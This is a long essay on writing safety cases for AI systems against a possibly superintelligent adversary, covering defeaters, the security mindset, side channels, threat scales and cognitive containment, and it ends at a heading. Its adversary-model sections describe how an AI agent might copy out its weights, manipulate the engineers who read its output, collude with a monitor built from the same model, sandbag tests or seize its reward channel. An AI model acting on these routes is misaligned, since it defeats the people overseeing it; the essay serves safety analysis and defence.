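# Writing AI safety cases against a superintelligent adversary

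## What a safety case is and what the security mindset adds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes it, usually before a big decision such as starting up a reactor or releasing an AI model. An independent reviewer checks the argument, and a regulator or a board of directors decides. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the starting point as an assumption that the system is unsafe unless a convincing argument shows otherwise. A record of tests run or standards followed is therefore not yet a safety case, because it doesn't explain why those tests and standards are enough.

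Safety cases spread after industrial disasters. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Until the 1970s, British safety law mostly prescribed a fix for each known hazard, industry by industry, and the rules could not keep up with the technology. A safety case makes the operator responsible for finding the hazards as well as controlling them.

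Nuclear power adopted safety cases early. The Nuclear Installations Act of 1965 made them part of licensing, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*. Today a licensed British nuclear site needs an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and its operator normally reviews the whole case at least every ten years. ONR's *Safety cases*, the guide used by inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives an example of a claim such a case might make: the fuel will hold in its fission products, both in normal running and in the faults that engineers anticipate. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) explains that the regulator rewrote the guide in 2026 because too many safety cases had become paperwork for the regulator instead of documents that operators use.

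In British military aviation, a single safety case covers the aircraft, its crew and the places it flies. In commercial aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each argue that their own part is safe. The Military Aviation Authority thinks this works because commercial flying, unlike military flying, happens in a stable and well-understood setting.

Safety cases for advanced AI are much newer. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers first define the system and how they plan to deploy it. Developers would then turn the vague claim that it "won't cause a catastrophe" into concrete ones, such as that a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) will not leave the server.

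### The parts of the argument

The single statement that the whole safety case is meant to establish is the top-level claim. Hawkins works through a small example, a pump that gives patients insulin. The top-level claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and each term in it needs a definition. "The pump" means the device in the design document. "Routine use" means use as the user's guide describes, and "adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as is reasonably practicable. The developers keep a log of hazards with three entries, so the top-level claim splits into three sub-claims:

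- The risk of hypoglycaemia (blood sugar too low) is adequately addressed.
- The risk of hyperglycaemia (blood sugar too high) is adequately addressed.
- The risk of infection is adequately addressed.

Each of these claims is broken down further until evidence, such as a test result, can directly support each part. The argument is the reasoning that connects the levels of claims, and safety case writers often neglect it. The Military Aviation Authority, drawing on the safety researcher Tim Kelly, warns that an argument is unfounded without evidence, which in turn needs an argument to explain it.

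The pump example also depends on the hazard log being complete, a premise that is not among the three sub-claims. This is a load-bearing assumption, meaning that the top-level claim does not follow without it, because engineers could establish all three sub-claims and still have an unsafe pump. In Hawkins's example the assumption is false, because the log has no entry for allergic reactions to the pump's materials, which experience with infusion pumps has revealed.

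A report like this is a defeater, a specific reason why a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in the case may fail. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by their target. For the pump, a record of insulin overdoses would rebut the sub-claim about hypoglycaemia. A badly calibrated test rig would undermine the evidence. The missing allergy hazard undercuts the inference, because the conclusion may be false even if all three sub-claims are true.

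A safety case is incomplete until its authors have dismissed every defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt, according to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). *Defeater Cards* (2026) adds that authors should write down their reasons, above all when they dismiss a defeater, so that reviewers can check them. Authors who want their system approved are not the best people to look for its faults, so *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends a counter-case, a structured argument that the system is not safe.

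The best-known failure of a safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006 one of them, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan when leaked fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft's safety case had taken nearly four years to write and cost more than £400,000. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and wrote its report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In a talk to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he recalled that 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had never been closed off or properly mitigated. His review, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case depended on that belief, which was false.

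Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable, though he wanted to rename them "risk cases". There is little evidence that they reduce accidents. Buhl and colleagues found few empirical studies of whether safety cases work, but report that most practitioners believe they do.

### Ordinary paranoia and removing assumptions

The Nimrod fire was an accident, but in computer security someone is usually trying to cause the failure. Engineers ordinarily think about how to make things work, while what people in computer security call the security mindset is the habit of asking how someone could make them fail. *The Security Mindset*, a 2008 essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier, starts with a toy ant farm that came with a card for the buyer's address, so that the company could post the ants. Schneier saw that the company would send live ants to any address written on the card. He also describes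 a student who collected her car from a dealership after a service by giving only her last name, and wondered who else could drive off with a car that way.

In the 2017 fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that this habit has an easier half and a harder half. The easier half, which he called "ordinary paranoia", is to imagine attacks and block each one. The harder half is to examine one's own reasoning for why the system is safe, and to redesign the system so that the reasoning needs fewer assumptions.

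His main example is a computer that has to check passwords. The simplest design keeps them all in a file, and an attacker who reads the file can get into every account.

A programmer with ordinary paranoia keeps the assumption that nobody can read the file and tries to make it true by hiding the file in a protected part of the disk. But the code that guards the file may have bugs, and there may be a way to get at the disk without going through that code.

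If the file is encrypted, the attacker also needs a key. But the computer must be able to decrypt the file to check a password, so the key is somewhere on the same machine. Encryption therefore only replaces the old assumption with a new one, that nobody can steal the key or trick the computer into using it. Hiding more keys in more places helps less than it would if the chances of finding each key were independent. With independent chances of one in ten, requiring seven keys would cut the risk to one in ten million, but an attacker who can read the disk directly can probably read all seven. Every extra piece of key-hiding code could also contain the bug that lets the attacker in.

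The third design stores a one-way hash of each password instead of the password itself. The hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who reads the file still has no password to type in, so the argument no longer depends on the file staying secret.

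The design still assumes that the hash is one-way, that users choose passwords that are hard to guess, and that nobody can read a password from memory just after the user enters it. Yudkowsky would also keep attackers away from the file, in case someone breaks the hash. And he would "salt" the hashes by mixing a different random value into each password before hashing it, so that an attacker who guesses at weak passwords has to attack each account separately.

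The sceptic in MIRI's dialogue objects that hashing is just a cleverer trick than hiding keys, so the two differ only in degree. Yudkowsky grants that the boundary may be fuzzy. The example still provides a usable test, which is whether a measure gives the authors more to reason about, as hiding keys does, or less, as hashing does.

The same test applies to the ways of answering a defeater. Hawkins lists five: rebut it, change the system or the argument, add an argument for confidence in the disputed point, add operating procedures, or monitor for trouble. Only changing the system or the argument can remove the disputed assumption, while the other four add support but leave it in place. That is often reasonable for an insulin pump, because no adversary is looking for the case that the support doesn't cover.

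### Failure by accident and failure by search

Yudkowsky uses a numerical example to show the difference between searching for a bad input and trying inputs at random. A program that accepts one kilobyte (8,000 bits) of input has 2^8000 possible inputs, or roughly 10^2400. Suppose 10^100 of them make the program misbehave. This is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but it is only one input in 10^2300. A machine that tried a billion random inputs a second would need about 10^2291 seconds, on average, to hit a bad one, while the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

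An attacker who understands the program can start from the misbehaviour and work back to an input that causes it, instead of choosing inputs at random. In a buffer overflow, for instance, the attacker sends text too long for the space the program has set aside, and the excess overwrites the address of the code that runs next. Random text would almost never contain a useful address, but the attacker can work one out. An attacker who is searching for an input can also learn from partial success. A lock with ten wheels of ten digits has ten billion combinations, but if each wheel clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 100 tries.

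For this reason, much ordinary engineering evidence does not hold against an attacker. If a component runs three million times without a fault, a standard statistical rule puts its failure rate below about one in a million, with 95% confidence. The rule assumes that future inputs will resemble the test inputs. Yudkowsky's program would pass that test, yet an attacker could break it on the first day. Calculations about backups have the same weakness. Two valves that each stick once in a thousand times will both stick once in a million times if the causes are independent, but an attacker will look for one cause that jams both.

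AI testing already faces this problem. Clymer and colleagues point out that some inputs that cause catastrophic misbehaviour may be too rare to appear in an evaluation but common enough to appear in use. Users may also, in total, put in more effort than the evaluators did to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules.

Small faults also matter more. The developers of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, treat any bug that could crash the system as a critical security hole, even if nobody can show how to steal data with it. Such a bug means that some part of the code is not doing what they believed, and they cannot know what else it might do.

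In Yudkowsky's account, the security mindset applies when something selects for the rare bad states. An AI system that searches for ways to reach a goal may do that, even without a human enemy. He recalls someone telling him that an AI was unlikely to improve very fast while running unattended overnight. He answered that the design should not depend on guessing the speed. The system could measure its own improvement and, past a set amount, suspend itself until a programmer had checked the progress. If that mechanism works, people no longer need to know how fast the AI might improve.

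A designer can go on finding and patching holes forever without reaching a secure design. Abram Demski, writing as abramdemski in *Security Mindset*, a wiki entry last edited in 2022, says that building a secure system takes a strong positive argument for its security. The argument should rest on as few assumptions as possible, because each one could be wrong. Each assumption should be very certain by itself, and the conclusion should be a meaningful security guarantee. "The passwords are safe as long as nobody attacks the computer" needs only one assumption, but it is worthless as a guarantee. Yudkowsky also notes that two true assumptions are better than one false one, so having few assumptions is not enough by itself.

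With passwords, attackers and defenders have comparable abilities. They know roughly the same mathematics, and years of failed public attempts to break a hash function are a good reason to trust it. A superintelligence, an AI system much more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, could find inputs that the system's developers would never find, and perhaps routes into or out of the machine that they had not recognized as routes. Their failure to find a hole would then be much weaker evidence that there is none. So what can people still justifiably claim about a system's safety when whatever is searching it for gaps is more capable than they are?

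## Why assume an adversary smarter than the authors, and how to specify it

People can build an adversary into a safety case without expecting an attack. Doing so settles what the argument has to withstand. In AI safety, though, the word "adversary" covers three different things:

- A human attacker, such as a thief who wants a model's weights or a user who wants help with something the developers forbid.
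- An AI system with goals that its developers did not intend. Researchers call it scheming if the system pursues them covertly.
- Strong optimisation without any hostility. A system searches for the best way to meet an objective, and the best way is one that the designers would have ruled out if they had thought of it.

Optimisation without hostility is the least intuitive of these. The biologist Michael Wade repeatedly selected populations of insects for having few adults. Some populations became less fertile or slower to develop, as one might have hoped, but in others the adults ate more of the eggs and larvae. Wade had selected only for small populations, and there are many ways to get one. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial*, an essay posted to an online forum on AI alignment, uses the experiment to show that optimisation can go badly wrong with no enemy present.

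Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, a wiki article that Yudkowsky and others last edited in 2017, gives an AI example. AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, acts to maximise the number arriving on its reward channel. Hutter imagined that people would control the channel and use it to train the agent. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing the channel from them. AIXI would then be working as defined, because its definition mentions only reward. AIXI would need infinite computing power, so nobody can build it, and the example shows only what its objective implies.

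Training can turn harmless optimisation into something that looks like deceit. Suppose developers train a superhuman programmer by rewarding it for fast code and penalising it for security holes. If it writes a program with a hole they can't detect, they give it the full reward, which reinforces writing holes they can't detect.

### The argument for the assumption

The argument for assuming a more capable adversary has three premises:

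1. The system searches more options than the authors of the safety case can.
2. If a gap in the safety measures would help the system's objective, the search tends to find it.
3. The authors cannot list all the gaps themselves.

If all three are true, a safety case should not depend on the system missing the same gaps that the case's authors missed. This holds even if the system isn't hostile, as long as one of those gaps would help it achieve what it is optimising for.

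Whether the system searches better than the authors depends on the field. By July 2025, AI was better at competition mathematics than most people who might write a safety case. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and earned gold-medal scores.

An argument can fail if it depends on nobody finding a better method. In 1960 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that the number of steps needed to multiply two n-digit numbers must grow like n², as it does with the method taught in schools. Within about a week Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, found a method whose steps grow only like n^1.585. A safety case that rested on Kolmogorov's conjecture would have had a false premise that most expert reviewers would probably have accepted.

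Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check proofs, which gives the system a reliable signal of success. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence of how well an AI could manipulate an engineer or escape from a data centre. Authors need to ask field by field whether the system exceeds their own abilities, keeping in mind that they may not notice when it starts to exceed them.

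The second premise, that useful gaps tend to be found, follows because a search selects for whatever scores well, including states that would almost never come up by accident. Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, describes an AI with an actor that proposes plans and a grader that scores them. The designers want diamonds, so the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would make. If the actor aims for high scores, it is looking for plans that fool the grader, because such a plan can score higher than one that makes diamonds. Turner sees no clever way around this as long as the actor is aiming for a high evaluation.

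Designers are also bad at seeing such plans in advance. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber once suggested that an AI rewarded for getting better at compressing its sensory data would do science and make art, since both reveal patterns. Arbital points out that the AI could earn more reward by building devices that encrypt long strings of zeros and then reveal the key. Each string looks like random noise until the key arrives, and then it compresses to almost nothing. Yudkowsky suspects that Schmidhuber's mind was reluctant to search for an option that would have spoiled the proposal.

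The best support for the third premise is a story about a password, also from Arbital. A builder writes a program that performs a dangerous action only if it receives the right 20-character password. He proves mathematically that the program can reply only "Yep" or "Nope" and never acts without the password. He also inspects the chip under a microscope. The machine sits in a fortress behind a door with 12 keys and runs on its own generator so that nobody can tamper with the power. A single network cable connects it to the outside.

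A cryptographer says the password will probably be easy to extract. The program compares each guess with the real password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so a guess with the right first character takes slightly longer to fail. The attacker tries every possible first character, keeps the one that takes longest, and then does the same for the next position. There are about 4 × 10^39 possible 20-character passwords using 95 characters, but this method needs at most 1,900 different guesses, each repeated enough times to average out network delays.

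This is a side channel, an unintended route by which a system leaks information or has effects. The builder's proof was correct, but it covered what the program replied and not when it replied. Adding more keys to the door would have made no difference. Timing attacks also work on real systems, and researchers demonstrated one against encrypted web servers in 2003.

Arbital borrows notation from mathematical logic to explain why the gaps are so hard to list. An engineer building a bridge has to show that some design stands up, while a security engineer has to show that a single design survives every attack. One working example is enough to prove the bridge engineer's claim, but no number of failed attacks can prove the security engineer's, because "every attack" includes attacks no defender has imagined. Arbital limits the claim to attacks the opponent can think of. This limit helps the defender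 a good deal against a human opponent, but safety case authors don't know where it lies for a superintelligent one.

### Objections to the assumption

One critic, in an unsigned comment under Arbital's article, separates two worries. Developers may optimise a system for some objective X and dislike the result when they get a great deal of X, or they may optimise it for X and get a system that secretly pursues a different goal. The commenter calls it "intuitive and pretty defensible" to assume that a maximiser might maximise very well. Assuming that any impressive result of gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of weights by which developers train models) may be a malicious superintelligence is much more speculative. The article argues for the first assumption but then treats the second as established.

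A reply in the same thread offers evolution as a precedent. Evolution selected for leaving descendants but produced humans, who have no explicit drive to do so and need technical training even to understand the criterion. The reply also points out that in both worries, the designer has fixed the flaws they could see and has to judge what remains, and a capable system pursuing Y may deliberately appear to pursue X.

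The commenter still has a point that matters for safety cases. A maximiser that exploits a badly chosen objective may do so openly, so testing can reveal it, but a system that hides its goal will behave well in the same tests. Evidence against one is therefore not evidence against the other, and a safety case that refers only to "the adversary" can switch between the two without the reader noticing.

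#### What caution costs

A commenter in the same thread points out that some proposals for controlling AI fail because they would make a system a hundred times as expensive to run, or because they work only if AI develops in an unlikely way. Others have flaws that only a determined search would expose. A researcher who spends years looking for these hidden flaws may neglect the other problems, so either focus can lead to failure. The commenter would begin with approaches that could work at all and become more conservative later, and guesses that this would have been right for early cryptography too.

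Yudkowsky acknowledges that caution slows development. In his follow-up dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a security expert estimates that a new kind of secure system takes at least 50% more development time than a careless one, or two more years, whichever is less, and calls this very optimistic. Secure systems also do less. OpenBSD offers less than a tenth of what the operating system Ubuntu does, because its developers can't review that much code to their standard. The expert agrees that most of this effort would be wasted on a product that handles no money or valuable data, isn't connected to the internet and can't hurt anyone.

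A reader of the dialogue asks whether lax security is a mistake even for banks. Thieves know most people's card details, yet the losses are a small part of what banks spend, and banks can refund them. Another reader worries that small security holes might suddenly grow. The bank example shows that a safety case can do without a superintelligent adversary when losses arrive in small amounts, someone notices them, and the bank can pay. An irreversible harm meets none of these conditions.

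#### Is alignment like computer security?

In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that machine learning, like most fields, is unlike computer security. He considers training a model fairly similar to raising a child, which parents don't do with a security mindset. In his view, there is no adversary during training. Users may attack a model after its release, but the models themselves "aren't keen to be jailbroken", as a summary of Pope's post puts it.

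Pope's critics answered that a neutral training process can still produce a system that isn't neutral. Pope agreed in the discussion that a misaligned AI would put its developers in an adversarial position, where a security mindset is appropriate. They disagree about how often training produces such a system. Pope expects training on large amounts of human data to generalise roughly as people want, while his critics think an aligned system is a small target that most training would miss.

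If a safety case relies on the claim that training has not produced an adversary, it has to support that claim with evidence. Pope's arguments could be part of that support, but the authors still have to state the claim.

*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* tries to explain where the pressure comes from without assuming that anyone is hostile. Developers always rely on some assumption about what their system will learn, for instance that training on one kind of task won't teach it to plan far ahead. They are safe however capable the system is if the assumption is true, but if it is false, a better learner is more likely to learn what they hoped it wouldn't. The developers would then be better off with a less capable system even though they are working to make it more capable, a conflict the essay calls adversarial.

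Deleting a dangerous subject from the training data, for example, may leave a gap that a good enough learner could fill by working from the remaining data.

A false assumption becomes more dangerous as the system improves only if the system also gains by exploiting it, which is why the second premise above mentions the system's objective. A reader of the essay doubts that a system's ability to discover a false assumption is what makes the assumption dangerous. A reactor built on a false assumption can melt down without understanding anything, and an intelligent system might notice a false assumption and ignore it or tell its developers. The reply that these assumptions are about the learner itself answers the point about the reactor, but not the one about a system that reports what it notices.

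#### The demand for a demonstration

Security researchers have a rule, "POC or GTFO", which means show a proof of concept (a working attack) or go away. The rule stops people from getting credit for vague warnings, which everyone forgets if they turn out to be wrong. When researchers announced Meltdown, a flaw in computer processors, they could show one program reading another program's passwords, which made the flaw hard to dismiss.

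In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar demand of Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. They complain that the pair's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers vague theoretical arguments, parables and analogies where a reader would expect evidence.

Asking someone to demonstrate a flaw is fair when they claim that a particular flaw exists. It is much less fair as a way to defend the claim that a system has no serious flaws, because whoever makes that claim has the burden of proof. A safety case makes such a claim, so a reviewer can ask why a gap couldn't exist without having to produce one.

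Cryptographers have also acted before a practical demonstration. They held a conference on encryption that would resist quantum computers in 2006, when such computers had factored no number larger than 15. But they already had a mathematical proof that a large enough quantum computer would break common codes. Software engineers likewise have thousands of past break-ins as reason to doubt any claim of flawless code. The record for AI is shorter, and a demonstrated exploit is still the best reason to fix one gap before another.

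#### Relative power

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, an essay from January 2025, questions whether a superintelligent adversary would be decisive. It argues that the damage a hostile AI could do would depend on its power relative to other AIs. With its present weapons, North Korea might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated because other states have as much power or more. People could also reserve a fixed share of computing power for defence. The essay grants that a single superintelligence bent on destroying humanity would succeed.

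This argument is about whether humanity survives, whereas a safety case is usually about one system in one setting. Other AIs can appear in such a case as guards or monitors, but the case then depends on the assumption that they are at least as capable as the system they guard and are really on our side. The authors have to support that assumption for AIs they may understand no better than the guarded system.

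The objection about cost limits the assumption most, because an insulin pump or a spam filter doesn't need a safety case that would hold against a superintelligence. The other objections mostly require the authors to state which adversary they mean and why they think it is absent or outmatched.

### A first defence that does not depend on winning

Yudkowsky doesn't expect people to win against a superintelligent adversary. A well-known book on cryptography distinguishes codes that stop a younger sister from codes that stop major governments. Arbital adds a third level, security that stops a superintelligence from getting what it wants, and calls it unobtainable. Even if people had it, they would find it very hard to know that they did. Arbital says that a security professional told to build an unhackable operating system on which the fate of the world will depend should answer, "Please don't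 have the fate of the world depend on that."

He concludes that the first line of defence has to be an AI that does not want to cause harm or get round the other safety measures. A concrete bunker packed with explosives may still be a sensible second line of defence in case the first turns out to be flawed. A comment quoted under *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* gives the blunter advice never to build a powerful adversarial optimiser, because doing so is a silly idea in the first place.

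Yudkowsky proposes checking a design against this standard by asking whether the AI would hurt people, or want to defeat their safety measures, if it were omniscient and omnipotent. He calls this the Omni Test. A design fails if the AI would prefer some unacceptable outcome to every outcome that people find acceptable. AIXI fails because it would get more reward by taking total control of its own reward channel than by obeying its trainers.

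A safety case should not rely on the AI being too weak to bring about the bad outcome. If the AI is searching for a way to do so, its developers are running a computation that will harm them if it succeeds, and they are relying on it to fail. Yudkowsky compares this to a space probe whose software would crash if all the other planets lined up. NASA's engineers would fix the bug without first working out how likely that is, because the software isn't supposed to crash at all.

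The Omni Test therefore does not count inability arguments, which are arguments that a system is safe because it lacks the capabilities to cause the harm. Such arguments can be sound for a weak system, but they stop holding as systems improve. A design that really passed the Omni Test would not become dangerous just by becoming more powerful.

Nobody can make an AI omnipotent and watch what it does, so the Omni Test has to be applied to a description of what the AI wants. Yudkowsky writes that there is no reason to build a harmful algorithm when "we are the ones laying down the algorithm". That fits AIXI, whose goal is written into its definition. Developers of today's models choose the data and the training method, then have to infer what the system wants from its behaviour and internal workings. They can aim to pass the Omni Test, but the test doesn't provide evidence that they have succeeded.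 A safety case therefore also needs an argument about what happens if the AI does want to cause harm, and that argument needs a description of the adversary.

### Writing an adversary model

An adversary model is a written statement of what the adversary wants, knows, can do and can reach. It defines which attacks "every attack" includes. Suppose a company wants to run an AI coding agent on its own servers, and the top-level claim is that the agent, which is the adversary in this case, will not copy its weights to an outside machine.

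The authors may not know what the agent wants, so they should assume it has the goal that is worst for the safety claim, which is to get its weights out. They should also assume that it won't give up. As a student in the early 1970s, Philip Zimmermann, who later wrote the encryption program PGP, invented a cipher that he thought no government could break. Years afterwards he found it in textbooks as a code-breaking homework exercise. According to Arbital, people who design such ciphers imagine an attacker who looks at the scrambled text and gives up. Yudkowsky suggests imagining that you are locked in the server and unwilling to lose.

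**Knowledge.** Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures a full description of it. Only the key, which is easy to change, has to be secret. By the same principle, a safety case for the coding agent should assume that the agent knows how the monitoring works and has read the safety case. This may well be true, since a model can learn from published documents and can often read the code around it. Some safety measures can't meet this standard. For example, if a test works only while the agent mistakes it for real work, the safety case should list as an assumption that the agent won't recognize the test.

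**Skill** is the hardest entry. It should be separate for each field, because an agent may be far better than the authors at mathematics and worse at something else. Any upper limit needs evidence, and tests give only weak evidence if the agent might be sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability). If the authors can't support a limit, they should enter "unknown", and then no step of the argument may depend on the agent failing to think of something.

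**Time and number of attempts.** If each attempt has an independent one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance that at least one of a million attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 10^−6)^1,000,000, or about 63%. A person could not make that many attempts by hand, but thousands of copies of a program could. An agent that learns from its failures would do better still, because its attempts would not be independent. The company can partly control the number of attempts, unlike the adversary's skill. The builder in the password story, for example, could have limited how fast anyone could guess but had not.

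The authors list everything the agent can read, write or influence, such as files, network connections and the engineers who read its output. Yudkowsky thinks it extremely likely that a superhuman adversary could manipulate people if it can show them information, because human brains have no security guarantees. If he is right, the agent could use anyone who reads its output to reach whatever that person can access.

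Safety plans often use one AI to watch another. According to Arbital, people who propose this rarely consider how the two could work together. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Researchers have written programs that cooperate reliably even in a single round. Copies of one model may not need anything so elaborate, since each can predict the others by considering what it would do itself. The authors should treat the agent and a monitor built from the same model as one adversary unless they have evidence against doing so.

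### Two existing scales and where they stop

Nuclear sites already use a kind of adversary model called a design basis threat, an official description of the attackers that an operator must design and test a site's protection against. The public version from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes well-trained and dedicated attackers who are willing to kill or be killed. They may split into several groups, carry automatic weapons and explosives, bring a vehicle bomb and have help from an insider. The commission keeps some details secret, such as the number of attackers.

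The design basis threat has a deliberate upper limit, so it also divides responsibility between the operator and the state. Under a separate American rule, plant operators do not have to protect against attacks by an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign government, and defence against those attacks is the state's job.

For AI, the best-known scale is in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. It ranks operations to steal a model's weights by the resources behind them:

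| Level | Type of operation | Rough limit |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional but opportunistic | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

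Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the five kinds of operation, OC1 to OC5. A developer at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 operation but shouldn't expect to stop an OC4 one. Naming a level is more useful than promising "strong security", because a reviewer can ask what supports the claim.

RAND's scale goes higher than the public design basis threat because it includes states, but it still ends at 1,000 people whose expertise is some years ahead of public knowledge. Both scales measure an attacker in people, equipment, time or money. These units work for human attackers because adding people doesn't change the kind of attacker, and defenders can practise against other humans. They fit a superintelligence badly because it could find kinds of attack that more people and money would not uncover, just as a thousand engineers with a billion dollars in 1900 would not have found a timing attack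 on a web server.

Both scales also treat what they protect as passive. Uranium and model weights stored on a disk do nothing to help a thief, but a running model could look for its own way out, starting from a position that outside attackers would need years of work to reach.

In a humorous passage reposted in *Mickens on Security* (Schneier, 2015), the computer scientist James Mickens reduces all threat models to two cases, in which the attacker is either Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, or not Mossad. By his account, a good password and some care with email will probably protect you against everyone else, but nothing will protect you against Mossad. This works as advice for private citizens, who can accept the risk from Mossad. People writing a safety case can't concede that nothing will stop the adversary that matters most and still conclude that the system is safe. They can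 narrow the top-level claim to exclude that adversary, or find an argument that doesn't depend on the adversary's skill.

### What Google DeepMind assumes

An AI developer can also state its assumptions about capability openly, as Google DeepMind did in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah, Irpan and colleagues. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. The paper is mainly about systems that match at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It has five assumptions about how AI will develop:

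- Developers will keep using roughly today's methods, with more computing power, more data and better algorithms.
- Human ability is not a ceiling for AI.
- Nobody knows when very capable systems will arrive, and it could be soon.
- AI that automates research may speed up further progress.
- Capabilities will grow without large sudden jumps relative to the computing power and effort that go in.

The paper also distinguishes misuse, where the user is the adversary, from misalignment, where the AI is. Mistakes, where an AI causes harm without knowing it, have no adversary. DeepMind orders its defences against misalignment in a similar way to Yudkowsky. It would first try to train a model that doesn't want to cause harm, then add monitoring and access controls that should limit the damage if the training failed.

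DeepMind's approach relies heavily on the assumption that capabilities grow gradually. If there is no human ceiling, people will eventually be unable to judge a system's work unaided, and DeepMind plans to have AI systems help them. That plan depends on each new system being only somewhat more capable than those researchers have already tested. DeepMind acknowledges that growth that is gradual relative to effort can still be very fast in calendar time if AI is doing the research. In an adversary model, DeepMind's skill entry would read "not far beyond the last system we studied". A safety case that borrows this entry should also say how its authors would detect that it was no longer true, and what they would do then.

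## Narrow and rich domains

Authors who can't limit the adversary's skill can try to limit its options instead. In tic-tac-toe, extra skill is useless once both players know the basic strategy. The nine squares can be filled in at most 9! = 362,880 orders, so anyone with a computer can check that the game always ends in a draw when both sides play correctly, and that even a superintelligence that kept to the rules couldn't beat a player who made no mistakes.

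Tic-tac-toe is a narrow domain, a setting in which the people making the argument can search all of an agent's options or put a firm bound on them. Yudkowsky calls a domain rich, relative to human intelligence, if it meets two conditions:

- The space of strategies is too large and irregular for people to search all the best ones.
- People cannot easily use what they know of the domain to set absolute limits on what can happen in it or what an agent can achieve.

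A domain is rich only if it meets both conditions, so a domain that nobody can search may still be narrow. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that a chess player has about 30 legal moves each turn. That gives roughly 1,000 possibilities for a move by each side, and 10^120 for a game of 40 moves each. Nobody can search that many games. But if one player has only a king and a bishop left and the other has only a king, no series of legal moves ends in checkmate, so neither side can win, whoever is playing.

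Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes another hard problem that isn't rich, in which the solution is a single peak on a flat plain. Guessing a random 20-character password is like this if a wrong guess gives no hint of how close it was. A superintelligence would then do no better than anyone else who made the same number of guesses. The builder in the password story thought he had a problem of this kind, but the program's response time revealed how close each guess was.

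Yudkowsky also sketched a spectrum of domains that runs from tic-tac-toe, chess and Go as pure logic, through tic-tac-toe in the real world, to the human brain, the internet and the whole world. Real-world tic-tac-toe comes after Go, even though Go has far more positions, because a real game has a human opponent whom a player can distract or bribe, and the rules of the game don't limit how.

### Cognitive containment

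Cognitive containment means being able to hold all of an agent's possible strategies in one's own mind. People can contain any agent that only plays tic-tac-toe, but not a strong chess program. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play at least as well by making the same moves. A spectator could still predict that Deep Blue would win. People writing a safety case may likewise be able to predict that an agent will reach its goal, but not how.

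An agent can be uncontainable without being more intelligent than people. It may be worse at the task overall but still surprise them by searching options they find hard to think about. A reader of *Advanced agent properties* complained that Arbital switches between extremely powerful agents and agents that are better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. The reader wanted controls that work across a wide range of abilities. This request is reasonable here, because a claim that a domain is narrow can fail against quite a weak searcher.

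Containment can also fail in a stronger way if an agent uses facts that people don't know to find solutions they wouldn't recognise even if they saw them. An agent that can do this is strongly uncontainable. Suppose someone in the tenth century wants to cool a house. They might think of building it somewhere colder or running a stream through the living room. They would not think of an air conditioner, and they would not recognise one as a solution even if they saw the exact blueprint, because they don't know how a gas's temperature changes with its pressure or how electricity can drive a compressor.

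Strong uncontainability matters for any safety measure that has people approve an agent's plans. If an agent is uncontainable only in the ordinary sense, a reviewer may not think of a dangerous plan in advance but can see the danger when shown the plan. With a strongly uncontainable agent, the reviewer could read the whole plan and still miss the danger.

### Flagging every reliance on narrowness

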